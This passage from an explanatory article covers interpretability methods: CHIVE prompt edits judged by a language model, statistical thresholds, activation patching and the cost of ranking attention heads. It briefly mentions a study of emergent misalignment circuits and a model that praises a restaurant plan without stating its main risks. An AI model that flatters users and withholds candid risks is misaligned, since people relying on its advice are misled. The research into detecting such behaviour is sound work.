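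In one case, a JavaScript function, randomNum(max, min), had misleading parameter names. When asked about randomNum(10, 2), Gemma 3 27B gave the range of return values as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The model gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model gave a wrong range in 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues call these results measured outcomes and use them as labels, while treating the written explanations as possibly wrong. But the measurements come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads each response and answers one yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the response gives the range as ending near "max". The outcome of an edit is the change in the share of yes answers. CHIVE therefore still uses a judge, but asks it for a narrow judgement instead of a broad one.

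The narrowness is an advantage. The system writes the question before testing any edit and never changes it, so the agent can't adjust the definition to suit its explanation. It is also much easier to judge whether a reply states a particular range than whether it is evil. For vaguer behaviours, the measurement has the same weaknesses as any other judged score, including errors that change with the edit.

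The thresholds guard against some of these errors. Karvonen and colleagues label an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. They exclude edits that fall in between. With 30 responses per condition and a rate near 50%, the standard error of a change is about 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but an edit with a true effect of 25 points would be labelled as not changing the behaviour about a fifth of the time. The method suits causes with large effects, and could not measure the small effects of most single heads.

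CHIVE doesn't rank components, since it changes only the prompt. Interpretability researchers have so far used it to test explanations. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that describe the target model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the difference in AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, between agents with tools and agents that read only the conversation ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the number of tool calls and token positions.

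The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. A judge found an explicit causal statement in one tool's outputs for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive and, ideally, testing them by intervention. They did not evaluate patching or steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

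The edited prompts could still help in a search for components. The two versions of the JavaScript prompt differ only in two names but produce very different replies, which is what activation patching requires. A researcher could copy each head's activation from the "a" and "b" version into the original, rank the heads by their effect on the probability of the correct range, then let the model answer freely with the top heads patched. If the wrong answer disappeared, this would link a known cause in the prompt to particular heads.

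### What each metric costs and assumes

The table compares the work needed to rank 368 heads using 50 prompts or pairs of prompts. For resampling, it gives the number of responses needed to detect a 2-point change from a baseline of 40%.

| Metric in the search | Work to rank 368 heads | Text that the metric depends on | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between two responses, by patching | About 37,000 teacher-forced passes | Prewritten responses | The pairs differ consistently only in the behaviour |
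| The same preference, by gradient | A few hundred passes | Prewritten responses | As above, and the effect is nearly linear |
| Movement along a direction | About 18,000 passes over prompts | Prewritten responses, to define the direction | The direction captures the behaviour and not its style |
| Programmatic check, by resampling | About 3.5 million responses | The model's own replies | The program recognises the behaviour in altered text |
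| Judge's score, by resampling | About 3.5 million responses, all graded | The model's own replies | The judge's errors stay the same under every intervention |

Contrastive latent circuit discovery falls between these rows because it ranks components with little compute, then tests sets of them using free generation. CHIVE has no row because it tests prompts, not components. A CHIVE investigation of one behaviour costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the model that runs it.

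Leaving the judge out of the search saves enough grading to change what a study can feasibly do. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, the judge graded about 1,700 replies per model in the main test, which covered the unmodified model, the selected heads and ten random sets. Spread over all 368 heads, the same number of replies would have been fewer than five per head.

For the restaurant advice, no program can recognise candour and there is no trigger to remove, so the best starting point is probably to measure the model's preference between prewritten responses. The researcher could write pairs of replies that match in length, tone and formatting but differ in whether they state the main risks, and have people check them. Ranking the heads by gradient on these pairs would take minutes. Repeating the ranking with pairs by a different writer would also be worthwhile, since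 a head that appears on only one list may be responding to that writer's wording.

The shortlist would then go through the same audit as in a judged search, which uses free generation and blind human ratings and also tests some low-ranked heads. The low-ranked heads matter here because a head that takes effect only after the model has begun to praise the plan might not affect either prewritten reply.
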